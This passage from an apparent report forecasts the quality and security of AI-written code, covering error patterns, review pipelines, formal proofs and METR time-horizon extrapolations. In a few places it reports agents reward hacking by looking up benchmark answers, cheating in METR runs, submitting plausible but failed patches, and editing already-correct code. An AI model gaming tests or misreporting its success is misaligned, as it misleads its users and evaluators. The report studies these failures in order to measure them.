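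The discrimination scores in the last column of the table are the most worrying result for software teams. Discrimination is the chance that an agent gives higher confidence to a task it got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent scores 0.54. If coding agents have the same weakness, a reviewer can't use their stated confidence to decide which changes need a closer look.

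### Errors that come back on every attempt

Two agents with the same success rate can benefit very differently from extra attempts. Suppose one agent makes random errors and has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while another makes systematic errors, always solving the same 80% of tasks and never the rest. If each agent gets three tries and a perfect test picks out any working result, the first agent's success rate rises to 99.2% (1 − 0.2³ = 0.992), while the second's stays at 80%.

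Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule: if p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over the conditions the attempts share, such as the difficulty of the task. The more p varies across those conditions, the less extra attempts add. Even with random errors, retrying only works if something reveals the failure, and nobody knows to retry when a flaw passes every test.

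In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per task. Many failures were systematic. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs, and every patch failed.

| Model | Runs that passed | Tasks with five failed submissions | Share of failed runs from these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 7 | 40% |
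| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Gemini's share is low partly because it often submitted nothing, which at least lets the user know it failed. The other models usually submitted a plausible patch whether or not they had solved the problem.

Mehta found that an agent's wrong patches for a task resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks did, and concluded that agents repeat the same misreading. The comparison exaggerates the resemblance, since any two patches to the same function will share some text. A prompt requiring agents to explain the bug before editing anything made little difference to pass rates, which went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5.

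The eight tasks that no model solved may be ones where the obvious reading of the bug report is wrong, but some could have bad tests, a known problem with this benchmark. Systematic failures can therefore reflect flaws in the benchmark as well as in the models.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide the best evidence that errors could become more random. They split error into two parts:

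error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that recurs on every run, and variance is the error that changes from run to run. For coding, each attempt was recorded by which unit tests it passed. If an agent's code passes a test with probability p, the total error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so variance makes up a fraction p of the error. Across many tests, this fraction is roughly the chance that a test which failed once would pass on a fresh attempt.

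The random share of errors rose with the number of actions agents took, both across tasks and when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs of the same task. The effect of model size was less clear. In multiple-choice tests of the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and, in a noisier trend, more random on hard ones.

Differences in run length may reconcile these results with Mehta's. GPT-5's runs in Mehta's study were short, averaging about 10 steps, and shorter runs were more likely to belong to tasks where every submission failed. Agents may settle early on a wrong reading of the task in short runs and drift in different directions in long ones. If so, the random share of errors could rise as people hand over longer tasks, which would make retries more useful. But the coding models Hägele and colleagues tested were all from 2025 (Claude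 Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini), and neither study follows one product line through successive versions.

Reasoning can make a model's errors less frequent but more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. But the models were wrong less often, and the set of problems on which they failed more than half the time shrank by a factor of 2.7. The tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, not code. If coding agents behave the same way, better reasoning will leave fewer errors, but voting among attempts will catch a smaller share of them.

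Different models make some of the same mistakes, which limits how much reliability improves when their programs are combined. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, that share was below 30%.

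*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program and their versions often failed on the same inputs. Coding agents produced 48 versions that passed a preliminary check. In tests on a million random inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Most of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

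Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The shared errors show that a better model won't remove every systematic failure. If a specification has two reasonable readings, a highly capable agent may choose the wrong one every time, as human programmers did.

### What training rewards

A coding model first learns to predict large amounts of existing code, most of it written by people. Developers then have it make many attempts at programming tasks, and they grade the results, often by running tests. This training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores.

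If those tests check only whether the code works, a program open to log injection can pass them and earn the same reward as a secure one, so training doesn't favor the secure version. It also doesn't favor a cleanly designed feature over one that an agent crams into a huge function.

The human-written code that models learn from in the earlier stage also has flaws. If most programmers write log entries without removing line breaks, a model will learn that as normal. The near-universal failure on log injection fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

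Hägele and colleagues describe how these incentives could matter more as models improve. They divide bias into a failure to achieve the training goal and a mismatch between that goal and what people want. More capable models should have less random error and get closer to the training goal, but the mismatch would remain and could eventually account for most of the error. Their own tasks had no serious mismatch of this kind, so they raise this only as a concern.

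Suppose, for example, that 100 changes contain 10 random slips, 10 misunderstandings and 5 flaws that training never penalised. If better models remove three quarters of the slips and misunderstandings, the total falls from 25 to 10, and the unpenalised flaws rise from a fifth of the total to half. The code is much better, but it still has more hidden problems than its test results suggest.

One experiment in Mehta's study suggests that agents have learned to produce patches even when none is needed. Mehta applied the correct fix before giving the agents the bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. Every model edited the correct code in at least 60% of runs, and some in up to 90%. Training on tasks that always require a patch would explain this behaviour, but so would a prompt that tells the agent to fix a bug.

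Reward hacking is a more direct result of rewarding scores. When Princeton University researchers audited their GAIA tests, they found many cases of an agent going straight to a website that hosted the answers. The answers were also in a folder the agent could open. The researchers have since removed them from the folder and blocked the common sites. An agent that learns such shortcuts in training could write code that passes the visible tests without solving the general problem.

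It is much harder to tell whether newer models cheat more or less often. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find cheating in its runs, and rescores the cases it confirms. This keeps confirmed cheating from inflating its time horizon estimates, but its results page doesn't give a cheating rate for each model. Counts from different benchmarks aren't comparable because each benchmark has its own loopholes, and a count may fall only because someone has closed a loophole.

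### Whether developers can reward quality instead

But developers can change the reward by adding security attacks to the functional tests, measuring how complex the code is, or giving a grader the criteria that maintainers use, as FrontierCode does. There is some evidence that targeted effort works. On Princeton University's tracker, agents' confidence has come to match their success rates more closely and they break fewer rules, while consistency and discrimination have improved little. The researchers suggest that developers have worked on the qualities that improved and not yet on the others. That is plausible, but they infer it from the results, not from knowledge of how the companies trained their models.

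A reward for quality also gives the model something new to exploit. For example, the training method SafeCoder probably taught its model to avoid risky operations instead of handling them safely. Language models that grade code can miss even basic faults. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) examined models that wrote mostly invalid code after further training. For 283 of 421 prompts, more than half of one model's answers were not valid Python, usually because of an extra closing bracket. The grader's score hardly reflected the problem.

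A Python parser would have caught those errors at once, so the sensible approach is to combine several kinds of grader. Code would have to run, pass functional and security tests, and then meet a reviewer's criteria. Grading maintainability takes a lot of work, because experts have to write criteria for each task, as they did for FrontierCode. Grading security takes less work, because one attack can test many programs. Developers who reward both should therefore make faster progress on security than on maintainability.

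Demand from buyers could motivate improvement, but buyers can judge some qualities more easily than others. A company that tries two agents for a week will see which one completes more tasks, but probably not which one leaves more security holes, and it may take months to discover which one's code is harder to change. Market pressure is therefore strongest for functional correctness, where models already do well. Public security rankings such as Endor Labs' could increase the pressure for security if buyers pay attention to them.

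Stronger models may also improve without any special reward, because they are better at inferring what users want. That would help explain why models have improved on CWEval without being prompted to write secure code, and why the two leading models' scores fell least when FrontierCode 2.0 put more weight on unstated requirements. But agents still miss most of the defects that the task description doesn't mention.

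Targeted training and better inference should produce different patterns of improvement by 2028. If developers train against particular weaknesses, only those will decline quickly. If models are getting better at inferring what users need, weaknesses that no popular benchmark covers should decline about as fast as those that benchmarks do cover. The results so far don't fit either explanation neatly. Models have improved on many weaknesses that Veracode leaves out, but most still fail on log injection, which both Veracode and CWEval have tested for well over a year.

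## Automated review, repair and proof of AI-written code

Developers can remove a weakness before release even if the model never learned to avoid it in training. For example, a scanner can check every change for log injection, and an agent can repair what the scanner finds. If these tools improve quickly, released software could get better faster than the code that models first write.

### From first draft to release

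An automated pipeline usually works like this:

1. A model writes a change.
2. The test suite runs on it.
3. A scanner checks it for security weaknesses.
4. A second model compares the change with the request and lists possible faults.
5. The first model repairs the code.
6. The tests and the scanner run again, because a repair can break something else.

The cycle repeats until the checks find no more problems or the pipeline reaches a set limit, and then a person decides whether to accept the change.

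The company in the earlier example made 1,000 changes a month containing 200 defects, caught 80% of the defects and released 40. Suppose it adds a reviewing model that finds half of those 40, and that every repair works. The company now releases 20 defects and its catch rate is 90%, although the first drafts are no better. A second review that also found half of the remaining defects would leave 10, and a third would leave 5.

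That calculation assumes each review is equally likely to catch any remaining defect. Suppose instead that 30 of the 40 defects come from blind spots the writer and reviewer share, such as misreading the request in the same way, and that each review catches one in ten of those and half of the other 10.

| Reviews added | Defects released, no shared blind spots | Defects released, 30 from shared blind spots |
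|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 32 |
| 2 | 10 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 23 |

Three reviews now remove 17 defects instead of 35. Real models share errors, and Nogueira and colleagues' voting test suggests that copies of the same model share more of them, so a model from another developer is probably the better reviewer. But a model may also recognise a flaw that it would have written itself, because it can be prompted to check security when it reviews code, and the prompt for writing code often doesn't mention security.

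### Finding and repairing known flaws

Models have become much better at this kind of review. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a test using 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code that developers had obtained from ChatGPT. The researchers ran several scanners, checked the warnings by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. GPT-4o detected and repaired about 50% of these in October 2024, and three newer models managed 75% to 80% in September 2025.

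| Model | Detected, of 56 | Repaired, of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 | 43 |

The three are too close together to rank. The test is also little evidence of how much a model adds to a scanner, since a scanner had already flagged all 56 flaws. It doesn't measure shared blind spots well either, because newer models were reviewing the work of older ones.

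Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested a full pipeline on four Claude models. Each model wrote Python programs for 26 tasks, repeating each task ten times in each of two versions of the pipeline. In one version, the writing model received a second model's review, examples of real attacks and advice on safe Python. The other version added warnings from two scanners. The table shows the average number of scanner warnings per program.

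| Model | First draft | Repaired after review | Repaired after review and scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |

Across all four models, review alone cut the warnings by 42%, and review guided by scanner warnings cut them by 57%. The models' first drafts varied widely, but their repaired programs were similar, with the cheap Haiku model almost level with Opus. For teams that can't afford the best model, a good review and repair pipeline may matter more than which model writes the code.

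Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a type of warning that the first draft didn't have. In the version with scanner warnings, Surikov counted 278 new findings over 1,040 repairs, or 0.27 per program. That is nearly half of the roughly 0.58 findings per program that remained, so a second round of repair would partly be fixing problems introduced by the first.

The 57% figure probably overstates the gain in security because the same scanners guided and evaluated the repairs. The pipeline also had no functional tests, so a repair that deleted the risky feature would have counted as a success.

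### False alarms

A reviewer that flagged every change would catch every defect but wouldn't show which changes were faulty. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes contain a defect, and a reviewer flags 80% of those along with 10% of the sound changes. It raises 32 correct alarms and 96 false ones, so three out of four alarms waste the time of whoever checks them. False alarms outnumber correct ones, even though the reviewer flags only 10% of sound changes, because there are 24 times as many sound changes as faulty ones.

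Models do raise false alarms. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, the models listed several possible vulnerabilities in a single harmless line that wrote a message to an error log. Checking scanner warnings by hand was also the study's main bottleneck.

Using a language model to filter scanner warnings might help. Surikov cites a system that cut false positives by 91% by having a model read the surrounding code and separate real warnings from spurious ones. A cut of that size would reduce the 96 false alarms to about 9, and most of the remaining alarms would be correct. But a filter can also discard real warnings, so its effect on the catch rate has to be measured too.

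Even a correct warning may not be worth acting on. Anthropic has Claude search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and outside security firms check the results before maintainers see them. Anthropic (2026) counts duplicates and findings that nobody intends to fix as true positives. That is suitable for measuring whether the model is right, but maintainers who receive more and more reports also need to know which ones matter.

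### More attempts or a cleverer method

*Beyond Passing Tests* reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code during or after the first draft. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. Nearly three in ten of the reported gains came with no information about functional correctness, and in about a quarter, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower.

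Many techniques also call the model several times, so part of their benefit could come from the extra attempts. To separate the two, *Beyond Passing Tests* gave ten techniques the same budget as a simple alternative called best-of-n sampling. The model writes several versions of a program, and a ranking program that gives weight to static-analysis results picks one. With 4, 8 or 16 calls to the model, this matched or beat the following methods in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures that the ranking didn't use:

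- asking for high-quality code in the prompt
- planning before writing
- having the model criticise and revise its own work
- adding a separate reviewing agent
- supplying related material for the model to consult

The measures included code complexity, ratings by two AI judges, and the security tests CWEval and BaxBench.

A separate comparison of 66 techniques on the open model Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result. Of these, 51 scored better than a single attempt, but only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce. Twenty-two did worse than best-of-n.

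Best-of-n is itself a form of automated checking, so this doesn't mean that automated checking is useless. It does suggest that most of the benefit comes from making more attempts and choosing among them, and that elaborate agent roles add little. The benefit therefore depends on how many attempts a team can afford.

With both Gemma models, the code chosen by best-of-n was functionally correct somewhat less often as the number of attempts rose. With more attempts, the ranking program is more likely to pick a version that scores well on the analyser but does the wrong thing. Ranking also can't produce a secure choice if all sixteen versions are open to log injection.

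Feeding a scanner's warnings back to the model reduced warnings by more than best-of-n did, but it also had the clearest side effects. An AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model, and functional correctness fell by up to 9.94 points on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. That loss may not occur on new work, because strong models already solve nearly all of HumanEval+ and have probably seen it in training, so most of their revisions start from correct code and can only lower the score. On contest problems published after the models' training, none of the techniques changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

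The security techniques in the larger comparison reduced the number of problems scanners flagged far more often than they raised the share of programs that were both working and secure. Results like Surikov's therefore need a dynamic test before they count as progress towards the security criterion. Better models seem more likely to bring such progress, since security and maintainability both rose with capability across thirteen current models.

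### Proving that a property always holds

Formal verification is a much stronger check than a test or a review. Someone writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the code must do or never do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code satisfies it, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. A test covers one input at a time, but a proof can cover all of them at once. There are about 18 billion billion possible inputs of exactly eight bytes, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years.

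Language models suit proof writing because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The checker is a simple program that shares none of the model's blind spots.

Until recently, such proofs took too much labour to be practical for most software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, required 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

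Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test into a specification, and Claude had to prove that the compiled program would never crash, misuse memory or fail one of its internal checks.

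Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and every input under 64 MB. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

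Comparing 123 libraries in weeks with one kernel in 20 person-years exaggerates the difference from seL4, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes, which is far more than proving that it never crashes. But Google DeepMind has since proved more demanding properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the library behind the messaging app Signal, down to the machine code that the processor runs. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, covering properties such as forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if somebody later steals a key.

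Attempting a proof can reveal bugs even if nobody finishes it, because the prover has to account for every odd case. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the standard Python interpreter into a proof language, function by function. They have covered 16% of it so far and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. A second agent reviews each translation, but because it could share the first agent's misunderstandings, the translation must first match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs.

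### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows only that code meets its written specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. To rule this out, the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

The no-crash proofs have the same limit. A program open to log injection doesn't crash when an attacker forges an entry, so it could pass. A specification requiring each call to add exactly one line to the log would exclude the flaw. It is only one sentence long, but somebody has to think of it. If the same model writes the code and the specification, both can contain the same mistake, and the proof then gives false assurance that the program is correct.

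Even a careful specification can differ from what people expect. In the same project, Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal specification of Python's behaviour. OpenNET reports that the new interpreter agreed with the standard one on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs. The other 850 or so were known edge cases, which may be harmless, but the proof alone hadn't revealed them.

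A proof also depends on assumptions about the software and hardware around the code. Anthropic's proofs assume a simplified version of Linux, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time, and they don't cover hardware faults. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory overflow in the runtime, the software that the verified code relied on.

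Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that AI-written proofs are very good at finding bugs but don't yet settle whether code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. For example, Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that in a cryptography project, Claude took no shortcuts in its proofs, but a mistake in the underlying definitions had weakened one of the theorems.

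Proof will therefore help file readers, encryption and network protocols much sooner than other software, because their rules are precise and change slowly. A company's internal reporting tool has vague requirements that may change next week, and no specification captures whether its code is easy to modify.

### Whether checking will be affordable

Sixteen attempts and several reviews for every change can be expensive today, but AI prices are falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The decline starts at 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and slows to 4.7-fold two years later.

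Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the figure may not apply to code. *The Price of Progress* (2025) includes software engineering and finds a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The table starts with an invented cost of $20 per change for a set of checks at the end of 2026, then applies the fastest and slowest of these averages.

| Yearly fall in price | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
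|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $20 | $0.12 | Less than $0.01 |
| 5-fold | $20 | $0.80 | $0.03 |

Either way, most teams could afford today's best automated review on every change by the end of 2028. The cost of running test suites and proof checkers will fall more slowly, because they run on ordinary computers, and Roodman and Bye find that computing power gets cheaper far more slowly than AI does. Teams may also pay for newer, more expensive models as they take on harder work.

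Human time soon becomes the main expense. If an engineer also spends half an hour on each change, at $60 an hour, the total falls from $50 to between $30 and $31 by the end of 2028, and it can't fall below $30 however cheap the AI becomes. Reducing it further means giving the engineer less to read, which is safe only if the automated checks catch what the engineer would have caught.

Low prices don't remove shared blind spots either. In the example at the start of this section, the third review may cost almost nothing by 2028, but 23 of the 40 defects would still reach users. Money would be better spent on checks that fail in different ways, such as a simulated attack, a proof, or a reviewer from another developer.

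Inexpensive automated checks would also improve human-written code. Users would get safer software, but the gap between AI-written and human-written changes might not narrow on the maintainer and field criteria, since both would go through the same tools. AI-written code could improve more directly on the security criterion if developers build the checks into their agents, because a single attempt would then include several rounds of testing and repair.

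### What people still have to decide

The proofs in the Signal project depend on about 26,000 lines that no proof covers. These lines define what security means for Signal and describe how the processor behaves. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. If a reviewer could read 200 lines an hour, the 26,000 lines would take 130 hours, compared with 32,500 hours for all 6.5 million lines of proof. Other projects could also reuse the description of the processor. But the reviewer would have to understand both cryptography and what Signal's users expect.

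Ordinary software needs the same kind of judgement, but less of it. A model can identify two reasonable readings of a request, but only the people who want the software can choose between them. They also have to judge whether preventing a rare failure is worth a delay, and whether a change that passes every check will make later work harder.

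## Extending the trends to 2028 and 2030

An extrapolation requires a starting value, a rate of change and a type of curve, and any of the three can determine the result. This section starts with METR's time horizon, the best-documented series on coding agents, to show how extrapolation works with a fair amount of data. That series measures capability, not quality, but the records on security and mergeability are much shorter and noisier.

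### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 task set, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take people from about a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it estimates how long a person would need. Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

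METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which METR (2026) sets out in a form equivalent to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The slope makes little difference near 50% and a huge difference near 99%, as two agents with the same 50% horizon show:

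| β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | 3 hours | 7 minutes |
| 0.6 | 12 hours | 71 minutes | 20 seconds |

The second row closely matches Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file, gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

METR still has too few short tasks to publish a 99% horizon, and a few failures on easy tasks can change the figure more than tenfold. When METR experimented with counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. By the formula, its 99% horizon would then be four or five minutes instead of 20 seconds.

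METR expects the 99% horizon to grow as fast as the others. By the formula, that will happen only if β stays constant, which makes every horizon a fixed fraction of h. But β varies a lot from one release to the next. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. Between Opus 4.6 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview two months later, the 50% horizon grew 1.5-fold and the 80% horizon 2.7-fold. Assuming a constant β looks reasonable over several years but not between successive models.

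### Carrying the 50% horizon forward

If the horizon doubles every D days, then d days after Opus 4.6's release it will be

12 hours × 2^(d/D)

The end of 2028 is 1,060 days after that release, and the end of 2030 is 1,790. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it would double 8.2 times by the end of 2028, making it almost 300 times as long.

The doubling time depends on which models the trend line includes. METR found 196 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate for models since 2023 is about 129 days, according to Metavert.

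| Models included | Doubling time | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 510 hours | 6,700 hours |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | 3,600 hours | 180,000 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 46,000 hours | 14 million hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the figures for the end of 2028 are about three months, 22 months and 23 years. METR rounds 196 days to "seven months", but seven full months are 213 days. Using 213 days lowers the first row to about 380 and 4,100 hours.

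Results from later in 2026 fit the faster trends better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from 12 hours in February, the 129-day trend reaches 40 hours in mid-September 2026, around the time Astra's first security scores came out. The 196-day trend reaches 40 hours only in January 2027. This is a rough check because the tasks have changed, but it counts against the slowest row.

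In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier jump in 2023 and 2024, which could make the trend since 2023 look too steep. But growth didn't slow afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 had a twelve-hour horizon a year later, a doubling about every 97 days.

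### How much the starting value matters

The 12-hour starting value is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 61 hours, and the estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Starting from that lower estimate delays every later milestone by only about three months, because an exponential trend makes up the difference within one doubling.

Small errors in the doubling time change the projection more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Even so, a doubling time 10% longer than 129 days would cut the projection for the end of 2028 from 3,600 hours to about 2,100.

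METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, only five of which are that long. METR's last update to those results, in May 2026, had no estimates for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 129-day trend predicts about 27 hours for that model's release date, so the first figure could be used to argue that progress had slowed down, and the other two that it had sped up.

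A projection of 3,600 hours is evidence that length alone will stop being much of an obstacle in self-contained tasks with automatic grading. It is weaker evidence that an agent will finish a two-year project half the time, because nobody has tested tasks of that length. METR also notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result, and the verdict on code quality depends on that kind of judgement.

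### Converting to higher reliability

The 50% horizon is of little use for a payment system. The next table compares the 196-day and 129-day trends, with β held at 0.6, the value for Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | February 2026 | End of 2028, slow to fast | End of 2030, slow to fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 510 to 3,600 hours | 6,700 to 180,000 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 50 to 350 hours | 670 to 18,000 hours |
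| 99% | 20 seconds | 14 minutes to 1.7 hours | 3 to 85 hours |

By this estimate, even on the faster trend, an agent at the end of 2028 could reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than two hours. The estimate could easily be too low, because Mythos Preview's slope of about 0.8 gives it a 99% horizon of just over three minutes, already ten times that of Opus 4.6. The estimate could also be too high if the curve is wrong for short tasks, where a model's occasional failures have little to do with task length.

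By the same curve, Opus 4.6 should fail a 20-minute task about 10% of the time. On the slow trend, the failure rate for a task of the same difficulty would fall to 1.2% by the end of 2028 and 0.3% by the end of 2030, roughly halving each year. On the fast trend, it would fall to 0.4% and 0.04% by the same dates. These rates cover only failures that an automatic test can detect, so they exclude security holes in code that works.

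### A horizon measured against people

People also fail at long tasks, so a 50% or 80% success rate isn't necessarily human level. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a measure that accounts for this. It fits one curve to a model's success rates and another to those of the people in METR's data, and finds the task length at which they cross. The model is more reliable than people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

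If each success rate depends on a − b × log t, where a sets the overall level and b the steepness, the curves cross at

log t = (a_model − a_human) / (b_model − b_human)

At the time of the analysis, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the people. But its success rate fell faster than theirs as tasks got longer, and the two rates crossed at about 4.5 hours. This crossing point had been doubling every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon had been doubling every 6.8 months over the same period.

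The formula becomes unreliable as the two slopes converge, because the denominator approaches zero. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was nearly the same as the human one, so its calculated crossing point was 444 billion minutes. That figure is an artefact, although it suggests that Opus 4.5 matched METR's human testers at every length in the task set.

Those testers may be a weak standard, since METR thinks they had too little incentive to finish the long tasks. Their fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks is 22%. If better-motivated people would succeed at 50% of those tasks, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 drops to 36 minutes. The projected date for models to overtake people at every task length moves much less, from September 2026 to the end of December 2026, or to April 2027 if people would succeed at 80%. All three dates come from a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a particular day,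 and the evidence for that curve comes from few models.

This measure compares AI with people, as the maintainer and field criteria require. But it relies on automatic tests, so an agent could beat people on METR's tasks of every length and still be worse at writing code that maintainers want to keep.

### Five curves for one security gap

OpenAI's functionality-security gap fell from 0.30 with GPT-4o (May 2024) to 0.13 with GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). Several kinds of curve pass through both points:

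- A straight line subtracts the same amount every month.
- An exponential curve removes the same fraction every month. Here the gap halves about every 21.5 months.
- A log-odds fit draws a straight line through ln(g/(1 − g)), where g is the gap. The result can never go below 0 or above 1.
- A plateau curve approaches a floor. The floor used here is 0.08, the gap that would remain if models kept failing only on log injection and response splitting.

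A forecaster who uses only GPT-5 and later models gets a fifth answer, because GPT-5's gap was already about 0.10 in August 2025.

| Curve | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Exponential | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Plateau at 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No improvement since GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The straight line reaches zero in early 2028 and would then turn negative, so it is no use for forecasting beyond a year or two. The exponential curve reaches the 0.05 threshold in the last days of 2028, and rounding in the original measurements could push the crossing into 2029.

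OpenAI's series has only three flagships. The first two can't show which curve is right, because each of the first four curves fits two points perfectly, but the third can test a forecast based on them. In August 2025, a forecaster with only GPT-4o and GPT-5 would have seen the gap fall by two thirds in 15 months. If the gap had kept shrinking exponentially at that rate, it would have been about 0.045 by July 2026, which would have met OpenAI's part of the criterion. The actual gap was nearly three times as large. The exponential curve therefore did poorly, but the flat line isn't well supported either, since it rests on two models whose difference may be noise.

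The criterion also requires several developers to get below 0.05. Google's gap has narrowed slowly, and extending its exponential trend gives 0.24 at the end of 2028 and 0.22 at the end of 2030. If Google matched OpenAI's average pace from 2024 to 2026, its gap would be 0.09 at the end of 2028 and 0.04 at the end of 2030. So if Google has to be one of the developers that pass, even this fairly optimistic projection fails the criterion in 2028.

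### When two measures disagree

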